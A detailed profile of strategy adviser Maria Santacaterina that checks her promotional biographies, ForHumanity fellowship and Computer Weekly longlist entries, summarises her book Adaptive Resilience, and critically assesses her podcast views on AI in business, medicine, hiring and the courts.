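# Maria Santacaterina: strategy adviser and author on AI and business resilience

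## Career, consultancy and advisory roles: her profiles and the outside records

Maria Santacaterina is an author, speaker and strategy adviser to company directors on adopting artificial intelligence. She runs a British consultancy that uses her surname, and Wiley published her book *Adaptive Resilience* in 2023. Her biographies describe an earlier career in the luxury goods trade and mention no engineering or AI research. She approaches AI from the viewpoint of the companies that buy it, whose directors have to decide what a system may do and who is responsible when it goes wrong.

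Those decisions belong to corporate governance, the rules and practices by which a company's board directs it, oversees its managers and answers for its decisions. In Britain each director owes the company legal duties, including one of reasonable care, and is listed on the public register of companies. Directors may hire a board adviser for an opinion on, say, a market or a new technology, but they can reject the advice, since the vote and the legal responsibility stay with them. Advisers do not go on the register, so it would not show the advisory work that Santacaterina's biographies mostly describe.

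Her other stock term is digital transformation, which means reorganising a company's work around software, data and, more recently, AI. A wallpaper maker goes through one when it replaces its paper order books with an online stock system, retrains its sales staff and closes a warehouse it no longer needs. In *Maria Santacaterina*, her speakers' bureau, Speakers Associates, begins its pitch by saying that directors have approved AI programmes whose risks they would struggle to explain under questioning. The bureau offers her to audit committees, chief executives moving AI from trial to daily use, and heads of personnel and compliance.

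### Education and the luxury trade

Nearly everything public about her working life before 2022 comes from short promotional biographies. One is from Speakers Associates, an agency that is paid to place speakers, so it is partly an advertisement. The AI Data & Analytics Network, a conference organiser, has a page titled *Maria Santacaterina* with the only list of companies. ForHumanity, a non-profit concerned with AI audits, has a shorter profile, and the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln prints an author's note with her book.

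The bureau, the conference organiser and the bookseller all say she has an M.A. in International Relations, and Speakers Associates adds earlier study in modern languages, philosophy and political sociology. None of them names a university or a year. Her working languages are English, French, Italian and Spanish, which the bureau promotes as an advantage for European boards that run AI programmes in several countries with different rules.

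The AI Data & Analytics Network credits her with more than 25 years in the luxury industry and names six firms, "among others":

- La Perla, the Italian lingerie house
- Liberty, the London department store and fabric printer
- Arte, a Belgian maker of wallcoverings
- Osborne & Little, a British wallpaper and fabric company
- Boarini Milanesi, an Italian handbag maker
- S&S Inc, a name too common to identify with any confidence

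"Luxury" here includes a good deal of interior decoration as well as fashion. The list gives no job titles, dates or results, and it does not show whether these companies employed her or hired her as an outside consultant. An export director of La Perla would have run a business, while a consultant might have spent a few weeks there. Searches that pair her name with La Perla, Osborne & Little or Boarini Milanesi find no record of her, so the biographies are the only evidence for her luxury career. The lack of records is weak evidence against the claim, since private companies seldom publish the names of managers below the board, and consultants are even harder to trace.

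The biographies also call her a board adviser, but none of them names a board she has sat on or advised.

According to ForHumanity's profile, she has worked in more than 100 markets, which is believable for somebody managing exports of lingerie or wallpaper through local distributors. According to the AI Data & Analytics Network, she has successfully orchestrated critically important business transitions in more than 100 countries. That is over half the countries in the world, or about four a year for 25 years. ForHumanity's more modest claim is safer to repeat, because there is no example of any of these transitions.

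### The same 25 years, told differently

The four biographies agree on a number and disagree about what it measures.

| Source | What the 25 years cover | Geographical reach | Present work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data & Analytics Network | Luxury industry | Business transitions in 100+ countries | Board adviser, Santacaterina Consulting |
| Speakers Associates | Advising senior leaders on digital transformation | No figure | Founder and CEO, Santacaterina |
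| ForHumanity | International experience | Work in 100+ markets | Independent CEO and board adviser |
| Akademibokhandeln | International experience | Companies "around the world" | Adviser to leading companies |

The conference organiser describes a 25-year career in luxury, and the bureau describes one of the same length in digital transformation. These could be the same years, since a consultant who helped a fabric company sell online in the 2000s could truthfully describe that work either way, depending on the audience. But the two descriptions give a buyer different ideas of her expertise. The organiser's suggests a luxury executive who turned to technology, while the bureau's suggests someone who has guided technology programmes since about 2001. The list of firms fits the organiser's description better. The bureau names no clients or programmes, and no public source provides those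 details.

The 25-year figure looks like a round number that has not been updated. ForHumanity keeps her photograph in a web folder labelled October 2022, so its "over 25 years" probably dates from around then, which would put the start of her career before 1998. Speakers Associates is now taking bookings for 2027 and still gives the figure as twenty-five years.

Where the biographies match, they probably repeat one account, her own, so their agreement adds less support than separate accounts would. ForHumanity's profile is in the third person until its last sentence, which introduces the phrase "adaptive resilience" with the words "which I call". The conference organiser prints a longer version of that sentence in quotation marks and attributes it to her. She evidently supplied at least part of both texts, and the bookseller's note shares their description of her as a "global strategic leader"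 (with a misprint in the second word). Speakers and authors ordinarily supply their own biographies, but confirmation has to come from other sources.

### The firm Santacaterina

Speakers Associates describes Santacaterina as a UK board advisory firm focused on strategic leadership and digital transformation. The conference organiser and the firm's own website call it Santacaterina Consulting. Both names plainly refer to the same business.

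The biographies don't give the firm's founding date, number of staff, clients or fees. ForHumanity's phrase "independent CEO" would suit a consultant working alone or with a few associates, though it could also fit the head of a larger practice. The earliest dated outside mention of the firm is in the trade magazine Computer Weekly, which gave her title as "founder and CEO, Santacaterina" in August 2022. She may well have started the firm years earlier.

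According to the bureau's outline, her talks give directors questions to ask before they approve an AI system and ways to test where human judgement should stay in a critical decision. Such a firm probably sells similar advice. A consultant doing this work would typically interview managers, review the plans for a system and report to the board on what could go wrong. Only her clients could say whether directors followed her advice and what resulted.

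### ForHumanity and the audit standards

Santacaterina's clearest institutional tie to AI is her fellowship at ForHumanity, a non-profit that Ryan Carrier founded in 2016 to reduce the risks of AI and automation. Its main work is writing criteria for AI audits, which examine an AI system and the organisation running it. For each criterion, the auditor asks the organisation for evidence and records whether that evidence meets it. For instance, a criterion might require a bank to name the person with authority to switch off its credit-scoring model. The bank fails that criterion if it can't produce the name and the written authority.

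ForHumanity relies on volunteers to draft its audit criteria and aims for criteria that an auditor can answer yes or no. It follows the model of financial auditing, in which the accountant who signs off a company's accounts should not also keep its books, so an AI auditor should not be the consultant who prepared the client to pass. The organisation also puts its criteria to governments and regulators, because official approval would give companies a stronger reason to be audited.

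ForHumanity confirms that she holds the title of Fellow in Ethics and Risk. Speakers Associates says she also contributes to AI audit and governance standards, and tells prospective clients that her views on governance therefore rest on "audit standards, not opinion". ForHumanity's own profile of her covers her languages, her markets and her interest in changing corporate culture, but does not mention drafting standards.

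She may still have done the drafting, since an organisation run by volunteers could easily leave such work out of a fellow's biography. A set of criteria or working group minutes naming her as a contributor would settle the question, but no such document has come to light. Her fellowship is therefore established, while the drafting remains the bureau's claim. Even a proven contribution would not support the point the bureau uses it to make, since people who write standards also have opinions.

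### Computer Weekly's list of influential women

Her promoters most often mention her recognition as an influential woman in tech, which is also the honour that outsiders can check most fully. The AI Data & Analytics Network writes that she was recently nominated "one of the most influential women in tech". Speakers Associates places her on Computer Weekly's longlist in its highlights, but in the biography below, it writes that the magazine named her among the most influential women in UK tech, without mentioning the longlist.

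The missing word describes a stage in a competition that Computer Weekly began in 2012 as a list of 25 women and expanded to 50 in 2015. Computer Weekly's *Nominate* (2026) explains that readers nominate candidates through a form and give their reasons. A panel of judges then picks the 50, and readers vote on which of them should come first. Since 2017 the magazine has also published the longlist of everyone nominated.

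Santacaterina is on Computer Weekly's *Most Influential Women in UK Tech* longlist every year from 2022, the year before her book came out, to 2025. She is not on the 2021 longlist. The list had more than 600 women in 2022, more than 700 in 2024 and more than 770 in 2025.

The longlist is very mixed. In 2022 it included Nadine Dorries, then the cabinet minister for digital policy, along with software engineers and the founders of very small firms. The judges had 50 places to fill, enough for about one nominee in twelve that year and one in fifteen by 2025. They consider each woman's influence on British IT, her achievements of the past twelve months, her public profile, her leadership, her potential and what she has done for other women in the field. A place on the longlist shows that somebody thought the nominee deserved to be judged on these criteria.

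Santacaterina's appearance in the list four years in a row may not mean that she was nominated afresh each year. The lists for 2022 to 2025 all contain the same misprint, "Net-a-Porter Goup", in Natalie Massenet's entry, so the magazine's staff must copy at least some entries from one year to the next. They do update others. Maria Axente, a few lines above Santacaterina, moves from PwC to her own company in the 2025 list. Santacaterina's entry reads "founder and CEO, Santacaterina" every time. It is good evidence of how she presented herself in 2022 and somewhat weaker evidence that anyone checked the entry in later years.

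None of her biographies explicitly says that she reached the top 50, and a bureau promoting her would probably have advertised that instead of the longlist. Computer Weekly (2024) announced Sheridan Ash of the charity Tech She Can as the winner, and Computer Weekly (2025) announced Naomi Timperley of Tech North Advocates. For 2026, the magazine closed nominations on 9 August and scheduled its awards event for 15 October, but a longlist for that year has proved hard to find, so it is unclear whether her run reached a fifth year.

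Santacaterina was on Computer Weekly's longlist for the most influential women in UK tech every year from 2022 to 2025. Her promoters, like some others, blur the difference between the longlist and the final list. London Business School's *LBS alumna Elisabetta Zaccaria named in 'Most Influential Women in UK Tech'* (2025), about one of the school's own former students, uses the word "longlist" only in the text below the headline.

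### The Thinkers50 nomination

Thinkers50, a London organisation, ranks management writers and gives awards every two years. The AI Data & Analytics Network calls Santacaterina a "Thinkers50 nominee" without giving a year or an award. The other three biographies don't mention a nomination, though the bureau's includes her podcast appearances.

Like Computer Weekly, Thinkers50 invites the public to suggest names before making its own selection, so "nominee" could mean that the organisation shortlisted her or only that one person suggested her. A dated Thinkers50 announcement naming her would confirm that she was shortlisted. So far the claim has only one source, which is promotional, so it does not belong among the confirmed dates.

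### Confirmed dates

- **16 August 2022:** Computer Weekly publishes its 2022 longlist, with Santacaterina on it for the first time. The date comes from a press record in the University of Johannesburg's *Media coverage* (2022), which concerns another nominee.
- **About October 2022:** ForHumanity files the photograph that accompanies her profile as Fellow in Ethics and Risk. The starting date of the fellowship is not public.
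- **2023:** Wiley publishes *Adaptive Resilience*.
- **8 August 2023:** She appears on the 2023 longlist, which the University of Johannesburg's *Most influential women in UK tech* (2023) dates to that day.
- **2024:** Computer Weekly includes her for a third year.
- **2025:** Computer Weekly includes her for a fourth year, still as founder and CEO of Santacaterina.

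## The book Adaptive Resilience and its argument

Wiley published Santacaterina's *Adaptive Resilience: How to Thrive in a Digital Era* in October 2023 as a 384-page hardback. It is a management book for directors, chief executives and other senior managers, though Wiley also recommends it to people at small firms and start-ups. She may have chosen the title phrase about a year earlier, since it appears in her ForHumanity profile, whose photograph dates from around October 2022.

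Agenda Bookshop, in Malta, gives 12 October 2023 as the publication date of Santacaterina's *Adaptive Resilience*. American readers probably waited until 20 November, the date the online shop BiggerBooks gives for the hardback. The library of Rabdan Academy, a security and emergency-management college in Abu Dhabi, catalogues the book under 2024 and lists 374 pages. Publishers often print the next year's date in books released in autumn. The ten pages missing from the library's count are probably the preface and other front matter, which have Roman numerals.

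After her name, Wiley's page also lists three institutions that her biographies don't mention: the School of Advanced International Studies at Johns Hopkins University, the University of Manchester and the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in China. Wiley doesn't explain her connection to them. She may well have taken her M.A. in international relations at the Johns Hopkins school, which teaches that subject.

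The table of contents gives the order of the argument and the space she allots to each topic.

| Part | Pages | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1–14 | 14 |
| 1. Vision | 15–38 | 24 |
| 2. Strategy | 39–62 | 24 |
| 3. Culture | 63–88 | 26 |
| 4. Growth | 89–114 | 26 |
| 5. Innovation | 115–136 | 22 |
| 6. Transformation | 137–162 | 26 |
| 7. Governance | 163–192 | 30 |
| 8. Sustainability | 193–218 | 26 |
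| 9. Evolution | 219–250 | 32 |
| Conclusion and epilogue | 251–282 | 32 |
| Notes | 283–364 | 82 |

No free sample chapter seems to be online. The public sources for the argument are Wiley's promotional copy, the library's summary and the notes to two podcasts on which she discussed the book. They include her main claims but very little of her reasoning.

### What she thinks is wrong with business

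Wiley's jacket text for Santacaterina's book begins, "Modern business models are broken." The publisher blames too much talk and too little action, technologies that erode civil liberties and privacy, an environmental crisis, and financial practices that damage the world economy.

A "broken" business model could be one that no longer makes money for its owners, like a video rental chain's after streaming arrived, or one that makes them rich by harming other people, like that of an app that sells its users' locations. The rental chain has an obvious commercial reason to change, but the app's owners have none unless their customers or a regulator give them one. Wiley's complaints about privacy and the environment mostly concern companies of the second kind.

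### What adaptive resilience means

Santacaterina uses the term "adaptive resilience" for the capacity of people and companies to evolve through technological change while keeping human values. Her fullest public definition, in the episode notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast interview *CAN MACHINES REPLACE US?* (2024), is a capacity to evolve and thrive amid challenges by using technology responsibly, without undermining human values and capabilities.

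Ecologists, psychiatrists and management scholars all study resilience but have never agreed on a definition. Many distinguish between absorbing a shock, adapting to it and changing into something new. Suppose a river floods a furniture maker's warehouse. The firm absorbs the shock if it claims on its insurance and reopens, adapts if it moves the stock to higher ground, and transforms itself if it gives up the warehouse and builds each table to order. Santacaterina's definition covers adaptation and transformation and adds a moral condition. A company that survived a bad year by secretly selling its customers' data would be resilient in the usual sense but not in hers.

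Santacaterina includes human values in her definition of adaptive resilience, so any company that meets the definition respects them. Only evidence can show whether such companies also survive longer or earn more than others.

She also uses "adaptive resilience" to mean more than a capacity. The Rabdan library's summary describes it as "a new methodology", a new growth paradigm, and a way of thinking and being. To test whether the methodology builds the capacity in a company, researchers would need a way to measure that capacity, and none of the public material provides one.

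### Changing from the inside out and the outside in

Wiley repeatedly says that a company should change "from the inside-out and the outside-in", but doesn't define the phrase. In management, an inside-out strategy usually starts from what a company already does well, and an outside-in strategy starts from its customers, competitors and surroundings. Wiley's description of the book roughly fits these meanings. The inside part would be steady investment in "people, processes, data and systems", and the outside part would be the company's response to new technology, the environment and society's demands for fairness.

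Wiley also promises help with "dynamic capabilities", a term strategy scholars have used since the 1990s for a company's ability to rebuild its skills and routines as its market changes. A high-street bank shows this ability if it retrains branch staff to advise customers by video before customers stop visiting its branches.

All of this is supposed to start a "virtuous cycle of growth", in which the company increases its profits and evolves at the same time. The jacket text doesn't explain how the cycle works. The idea is probably that when a company treats people well, they trust it, do more work for it and buy more from it, and it spends part of the extra profit on treating them even better.

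The long chapter on governance covers oversight by directors. Agenda Bookshop's page lists "dynamic governance" among the book's keywords, which presumably means that a board revises its rules as a technology changes instead of approving a system only once. The management scholars Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026) have since made a similar case about AI in *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*. They argue that new risks arise both while a company develops an AI system and after it starts using it, so governance has to adapt throughout.

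### Where AI comes in

Wiley's jacket text refers to "new frontier technologies", which it says business leaders should steer in the right direction, and to a sustainable digital future, but it never mentions AI by name. AI is much more prominent in Agenda Bookshop's keywords, which include ChatGPT, OpenAI, machine learning, large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and foundation models (large models that companies adapt to many tasks). The list also includes climate change, fossil fuels and renewable energy.

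Wiley's keywords for *Adaptive Resilience* include Bard, a chatbot that Google announced in February 2023 and renamed a year later. They show that Wiley was selling the book partly to people interested in the chatbots of 2023. Publishers choose keywords to help shoppers find a book, so the keywords are a poor measure of how many pages each subject gets.

In *Remembering Human Resilience in the age of A.I. with Maria Santacaterina*, an episode of the philosopher Andrea Hiott's podcast *Love & Philosophy*, Santacaterina discussed what the book means for AI. According to the episode notes, the conversation stressed that technology should complement human capabilities, not replace them. This is the most practical rule in the public material, because a board can apply it to a particular purchase.

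A second description of the book doesn't mention technology. QBD Books, an Australian chain, uses it and gives the length as 256 pages, as does Scorpio Books in New Zealand for the hardback. In this version, a company changes only "from the inside-out", and the cycle of growth "helps humanity evolve", whereas in Wiley's current copy it helps the enterprise.

The finished book must have more than 256 pages, since its conclusion starts on page 251 and its index on page 367. Publishers send shops an estimated length and a provisional description well before a book is ready, and the two shops may never have updated theirs. If so, Wiley added the technology later, perhaps after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But neither shop's page is known to date from before publication, and QBD's was advertising a Christmas 2024 catalogue. The Rabdan library's summary is also evidence against a later addition.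 It was apparently written before the book was finished, since it describes what the book "will offer", yet it already gives a sustainable digital future as the aim. The growth in emphasis is therefore unproven.

### How she links human values to profit

The library's summary makes the boldest claim for the link between values and business success, calling actions that rest on universal human values "optimal to all aspects of business" and listing higher profits first among the benefits. It also claims that a business can excel only by creating a "win-win situation". Wiley's jacket text includes justice, fairness, social equity and human wellbeing among her principles.

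"Optimal" is a strong word. It is easy to believe that decent treatment of customers often pays. If acting on human values is optimal for profit, though, no other course would ever earn the company more, and a single profitable piece of bad behaviour would refute the claim. For it to hold, several other things have to be true:

- People share some values widely enough to call them universal, and a board can work out what those values require in a particular decision.
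- Customers, employees or investors notice how the company behaves. Shoppers cannot reward a retailer for protecting their data if they never learn what it does with the data.
- They care enough to act on it, by staying loyal, working harder or paying more, and their response is worth more than the good behaviour costs.
- The reward arrives before the company runs out of money or the directors lose their jobs, and competitors with lower standards don't take the market in the meantime.

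These conditions hold in some markets. For example, a restaurant with regular customers soon loses them if it serves bad fish. The conditions are much weaker where customers buy once, cannot judge quality or have nowhere else to go.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with her diagnosis. If invading people's privacy were bad for profits, companies should have been giving it up without a new paradigm. She could reply that managers look only a quarter or two ahead and miss the larger profits that trust would bring later. That is a reasonable defence, but it turns the claim into one about the long run, and a board would then need to know how long to wait. She could also say that companies should respect human values even when it costs them money. Many readers would agree, but she would then have to drop the word "optimal".

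### An invented case: a retailer and its chatbot

An imaginary British furniture retailer receives a million customer enquiries a year. Each enquiry costs it £4 when staff answer and 50p when a chatbot does. Managers propose giving the chatbot 800,000 enquiries, including most complaints, which would save £2.8 million a year and remove 120 of the 150 customer service jobs.

Under Santacaterina's approach, the board would ask more than whether the chatbot works. Because she thinks technology should complement people, the directors would ask which enquiries need human judgement, such as a complaint about a bunk bed that collapsed under a child. She has warned that AI systems often rely on past data, so the directors would also ask what the chatbot tells customers on the day the returns policy changes. They would want to know who reviews its mistakes, what happens to customers' messages and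 whether the company will retrain the staff it no longer needs. She also wants technology to preserve human agency, which is people's capacity to form their own purposes and act on them. The company could do this for customers simply by adding a button that connects them to a person.

A board that asked these questions might prefer a smaller plan, with the chatbot handling only the 500,000 routine enquiries about deliveries and opening hours. This saves £1.75 million, which is £1.05 million less than the managers' plan. If the average customer brings in £20 of profit a year, the smaller plan has to keep 52,500 customers who would otherwise have left to make up the difference. If it keeps 60,000, the retailer earns more by treating people better, and her link between values and profit holds.

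Now suppose it keeps only 30,000, worth £600,000. The smaller plan then leaves the retailer £450,000 a year worse off. The public account of her approach gives the board no rule for this case. The directors could bet that the loyalty will grow, but they would need some idea of when to give up. They could accept the loss in order to do the right thing, but they would have to decide how much loss is too much. British company law only partly answers these questions. It requires directors to promote the success of the company for its shareholders while having regard to employees, customers and the community, but lets them judge how to weigh these interests.

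Values can also conflict, as fairness to staff and the wellbeing of customers do here. Even the smaller plan threatens 75 jobs. Keeping them all would mean higher prices, and some customers would rather have an instant answer at midnight than a kind one the next morning. Calling both values universal does not establish which should take priority.

The choice gets harder as chatbots improve, because much of the case for keeping people on complaints is that a chatbot will get some of them wrong. If chatbots handled complaints as accurately as staff do, the board would have to decide whether customers and employees still lose something when a machine does the work. Santacaterina's rule about complementing people implies that they do, but defending it would then require reasons other than the machine's errors.

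### Evidence and reception

Wiley says the book contains real-life case studies and draws on research from several disciplines, and calls its guidance "solidly rooted in the best scientific evidence available today". Wiley does not identify any company, study or dataset in the promotional copy.

The book's 82 pages of notes are the best public sign of research, at about one page for every three and a half of text, which is a lot for a management book. They suggest that she read widely and gives readers the means to check her claims. But we can't tell from the number of notes whether the research supports the claim about profit. A case study of a considerate company that prospered is weak support, because other considerate companies may have gone bankrupt and a prosperous company can better afford to be considerate. A good test would follow similar companies that made different choices and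 compare their profits some years later.

The jacket text also says that the book "will guarantee fluidity in your Enterprise". No management book could guarantee that, and Wiley's marketing staff probably wrote the sentence.

There appears to be no independent review of the book in the business press or academic journals. The closest is a listing on the website of Crowdsourcing Week, a business network, marked "Recommended by Epi Ludvik". Its "Editor's note" repeats Wiley's description word for word and doesn't explain what Ludvik liked about the book. Rabdan's catalogue shows one copy there and another at Zayed Military University, with no reader ratings. Podcast hosts have given Santacaterina far more attention. Her interview on *Machine Learning Street Talk* lasted two and a half hours and was mostly about human and machine intelligence.

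## Talks and interviews: how she came to AI and what she says about it

Santacaterina has explained her views on AI mostly on podcasts, and at least three interviews came out within about a year of her book. The longest appeared on 6 May 2024 on Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe's show about AI, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. She spoke with Andrea Hiott for 80 minutes on Love & Philosophy, in an episode released on 25 August 2024, according to the podcast directory *Explore every episode of Love & Philosophy*. She also appeared on the seventh episode of The Only Constant, Lasse Rindom's podcast about how organisations adopt AI. The episode page is undated, but the podcast released its first four episodes about a week apart, starting on 24 November 2023, so hers probably came out in early 2024.

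The shows wrote their own episode notes. A blunt phrase in them may be a producer's summary of something she put more carefully.

### From the humanities to AI

Santacaterina seems to approach AI by first asking what people are. In her interview with Scarfe, they discussed her book, the nature of life, and human agency for 18 minutes before turning to technology. Hiott brought up the humanities three minutes into a conversation with her, in a short segment called "The Intersection of Humanities and AI". The notes to the two interviews don't explain why or when she took up the subject of AI.

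The best clue in her own words to how she came to AI is a statement that the AI Data & Analytics Network prints with her biography. In it she calls becoming "future-fit" a "critical business imperative" and lists "exponential technological disruption" among the pressures on companies. On this account, AI is the latest pressure a business has to cope with, which is probably how a commercial manager would encounter it. According to the notes to The Only Constant, she held chief executive, senior executive and chief commercial officer roles at luxury brands and retailers, but the notes don't specify which role she held at which firm. They also list Samuel & Sons, which is probably the "S&S Inc" on the conference organiser's list.

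Her speakers' bureau, Speakers Associates, says her humanities background helps her explain how regulators, customers and employees experience AI decisions. This is plausible, since someone who has studied politics and philosophy may well see sooner than an engineer why customers will resent a refusal that nobody can explain. But a humanities degree is less help in judging what AI systems can and cannot do, which is the subject of her strongest statements in the interviews.

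### Consciousness, empathy and intuition

According to the notes to *CAN MACHINES REPLACE US?*, the interview with Scarfe, she thinks AI processes data and lacks consciousness, empathy and intuition.

Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee. She may well be right that AI systems have none, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. Asking a chatbot doesn't help, since it learned to write from the work of conscious people and would produce sentences about feelings whether or not it had any. The fact that AI processes data doesn't settle the question either, because a neuroscientist could describe the brain in the same terms.

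Empathy can mean sharing another person's feelings, or recognising them and responding well. A machine without experiences cannot share a feeling, but it can often respond well. When a widow writes to close her late husband's bank account, a chatbot can offer condolences, leave out the sales pitch and send the right form. Some customers would be satisfied with that, but others would feel cheated if they learned that nobody felt the sympathy it expressed.

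Her claim about intuition is the weakest. Psychologists generally use the word for quick judgements made without conscious steps. Scarfe's interview touched on "System 1 and 2", terms for fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made popular. A neural network that recognises a face does something close to fast thinking, since it gives an answer at once and cannot list its reasons. If intuition also requires a feeling of knowing, her claim is again about consciousness.

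### New ideas and the Unique Games Conjecture

According to the show's notes, she also believes that AI cannot understand or generate "new, intrinsic meaning or ideas as humans do". This view was easier to defend in May 2024, when chatbots imitated other people's prose fluently but still made mistakes in school mathematics.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about problems like that of a decorator who has to paint 1,000 hotel rooms and can choose from 100 colours. The owner has a long list of rules, each linking two rooms, and once the decorator picks a colour for one of them, the rule allows exactly one colour for the other. If all the rules are compatible, the job is easy, because the decorator can pick a colour for the first room, follow the rules from room to room, and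 start again with another colour if that one leads to a clash.

If even a few rules conflict with the rest, that method can fail, because one bad rule sends the wrong colour down the whole corridor. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a hotel where the decorator could obey nearly all the rules from one where the decorator could obey hardly any at once. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of others, and most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. The proof implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is also NP-hard to beat the standard approximations even slightly.

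In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. A construction in this field is usually a method for turning one problem into another, and finding the right one is often the creative part of a proof.

If mathematical ideas count as ideas, the plain version of Santacaterina's claim is false. She could object that the system learned from decades of human papers and that people chose the problem, but the same is true of most doctoral students. She could also stress the words "as humans do", since the AI may well have found its proof very differently from a mathematician. But a company that pays for research mainly wants to know whether the idea works.

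She has a better defence in the word "intrinsic". The proof means a great deal to people who had wondered about the question for 24 years, but nothing in it shows that it meant anything to the system. That part of her claim is about experience, and no theorem can refute it. A board still needs to separate it from the claim that machines cannot have ideas. A drug company that kept AI out of its search for new compounds because it believed that second claim would be making an expensive mistake.

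### Decisions that rely on old data

Her warning about past data holds up much better, partly because it is more modest. According to the notes to *CAN MACHINES REPLACE US?*, she thinks relying on such data can make decisions outdated or wrong if people don't manage the systems carefully.

She and Scarfe spent about three minutes on hiring, which is a good example. Suppose an engineering firm trains software on 2,000 past applications. The firm hired 180 of the 1,500 men who applied, or 12%, and 20 of the 500 women, or 4%. Software that learns to copy those decisions will probably favour men. Deleting the applicants' sex may not help, since the software can find clues to it in a school's name or a career break. The software may still look accurate in testing, because the firm tests it against the same decisions. If the firm has since moved from diesel engines to batteries, the software will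 also favour skills the firm no longer needs.

The firm can address the change in its business by retraining the software on newer records. The unfairness is harder to fix because somebody has to decide what a fair record would have looked like. Two other segments of the interview, "We Are Being Pigeonholed" and "Tyranny of Categorisation", suggest that she also objects to judging people by group averages.

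Human recruiters also learn from the past, and in this example the software copied their decisions. A board choosing between recruiters and the software needs to know which makes fewer bad decisions, but she warns only about the software.

### Medicine and the courts

Santacaterina worries most about overreliance on AI in healthcare, the justice system and business. She accepts AI as a tool in these fields but thinks it should not replace human judgement.

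Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) seriously challenges the medical part of this view. Microsoft tested its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

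These results contradict a common reason for leaving diagnosis to doctors, that they are more likely to be right. They also make it less obvious that a doctor should check the AI's work. Suppose the AI diagnoses 83 of 100 hard cases correctly. A doctor then reviews them all, correcting five wrong diagnoses but making 15 correct ones wrong. Together they get 73 right, ten fewer than the AI alone. Checking improves accuracy only if the doctor corrects more diagnoses than he gets wrong by changing them.

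Doctors might do better than this in practice. Specialists could outscore generalists on the hard cases, and real patients give cues that simulated ones don't, such as a limp or an attempt to hide a bruise. Microsoft's experiment cannot show how much these differences matter in a hospital.

Even a perfect diagnosis leaves a decision to make. If the AI correctly finds a slow-growing prostate cancer in a man of 82, surgery might lengthen his life or might only leave him incontinent. He has to choose which risk to take, and he may want to discuss it with someone who has watched other patients live with the result. Somebody also has to answer for the operation if it goes wrong. Santacaterina's case for human judgement still holds here, but it depends on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's responsibility rather than the machine's mistakes.

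Her case is even stronger in the courts than in medicine, because no test can show that four years was the right sentence for a burglary, while later tests can often confirm or refute a diagnosis. The judge has to weigh punishment, mercy and public safety, and people disagree about how much each should count. A defendant also needs reasons that a lawyer can challenge on appeal. Better AI might help a judge find similar cases, but the judge would still have to weigh these aims and give reasons.

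### Artificial general intelligence and human agency

Scarfe's interview has a 13-minute segment called "The AGI Delusion". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. According to the show's notes, Santacaterina is sceptical of claims that anyone will achieve AGI or that machines will surpass people in every respect. She argues that these claims do not account for the complexity of human intelligence and consciousness, which she says machines cannot fully replicate.

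This is a reasonable argument against promises to build an artificial person. It is much weaker against AGI in the usual sense, which is about performance. Developers built a system that outscored physicians without replicating a physician's mind. If other systems did the same in law, accounting, engineering and most other desk work, they would amount to AGI even if none of them was conscious. The results in mathematics and medicine make "delusion" a poor word for this prospect, though they don't prove that it will happen soon.

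Her concern for human agency doesn't depend on machines being limited in any particular way. One segment of the interview contrasts agency with autonomy. In the ordinary sense of the words, a warehouse robot that finds its way without a driver is autonomous, but the warehouse's owner decides what it fetches. People can lose agency even if machines gain none. A loan officer who approves whatever even simple software recommends has stopped using his own judgement.

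Another segment, titled "GPT-laziness Syndrome", is probably about people who let chatbots think for them, though the title could also refer to users' complaints in late 2023 that ChatGPT itself had become lazy. Speakers Associates makes a similar point about people in her profile, calling human judgement "the asset most easily eroded in the rush to automate".

Her best answer to Microsoft's results may be that doctors could lose their skills. The more diagnoses AI makes, the less practice doctors get, and one day the system may fail when nobody on the ward can make a diagnosis without it. Keeping doctors in practice would guard against this, but letting them diagnose real patients less accurately than the AI would put those patients at risk. It would be safer to have doctors practise on old cases.

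She goes further in *CAN MACHINES REPLACE US?*, where, according to the notes, she calls efforts to automate or standardise complex human actions misguided and potentially dehumanising. This is too strong as a general rule. Surgical teams use standard checklists to avoid mistakes such as operating on the wrong knee, and few patients would find that dehumanising. Her objection makes more sense when the standard leaves no room for unusual cases. The Only Constant lists a milder version of her view, the importance of adapting technology to human needs, among the topics of her interview with Rindom.

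### What boards should ask

The most detailed account of Santacaterina's advice to directors comes from Speakers Associates, a bureau that offers a talk on the questions a board should ask before approving an AI system. The bureau doesn't list the questions, but it complains of boards that cannot explain how their own AI programmes might fail, which regulations they might break and what they would do to people. Neither long interview was mainly about company boards. Hiott's came closest, with a ten-minute segment near the end on ethics, governance and the future of AI.

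Suppose an insurer's managers want AI to settle all home insurance claims under £5,000. The bureau's complaint and her interviews suggest questions along these lines:

- **How could it fail?** The system might keep refusing claims from a street that used to flood, years after the council built a flood wall.
- **Which rules apply?** An insurer that works in several countries may have to explain a refusal differently in each.
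- **What happens to people?** The directors should know what the claims staff will do next, and how a customer who cannot use the app makes a claim.
- **Who is in charge of it?** One named manager should have the power to switch the system off and a duty to report its mistakes.

The last question matters because directors cannot pass their legal duties to software. A contract may oblige the supplier to pay for some mistakes, but the board still has to show that it took reasonable care when it approved the system. The bureau also promises to explain how audit standards, including those of ForHumanity, where she is a fellow, "reshape accountability". An audit could at least confirm that the named manager exists and has the power to switch the system off, rather than being there only to take the blame.

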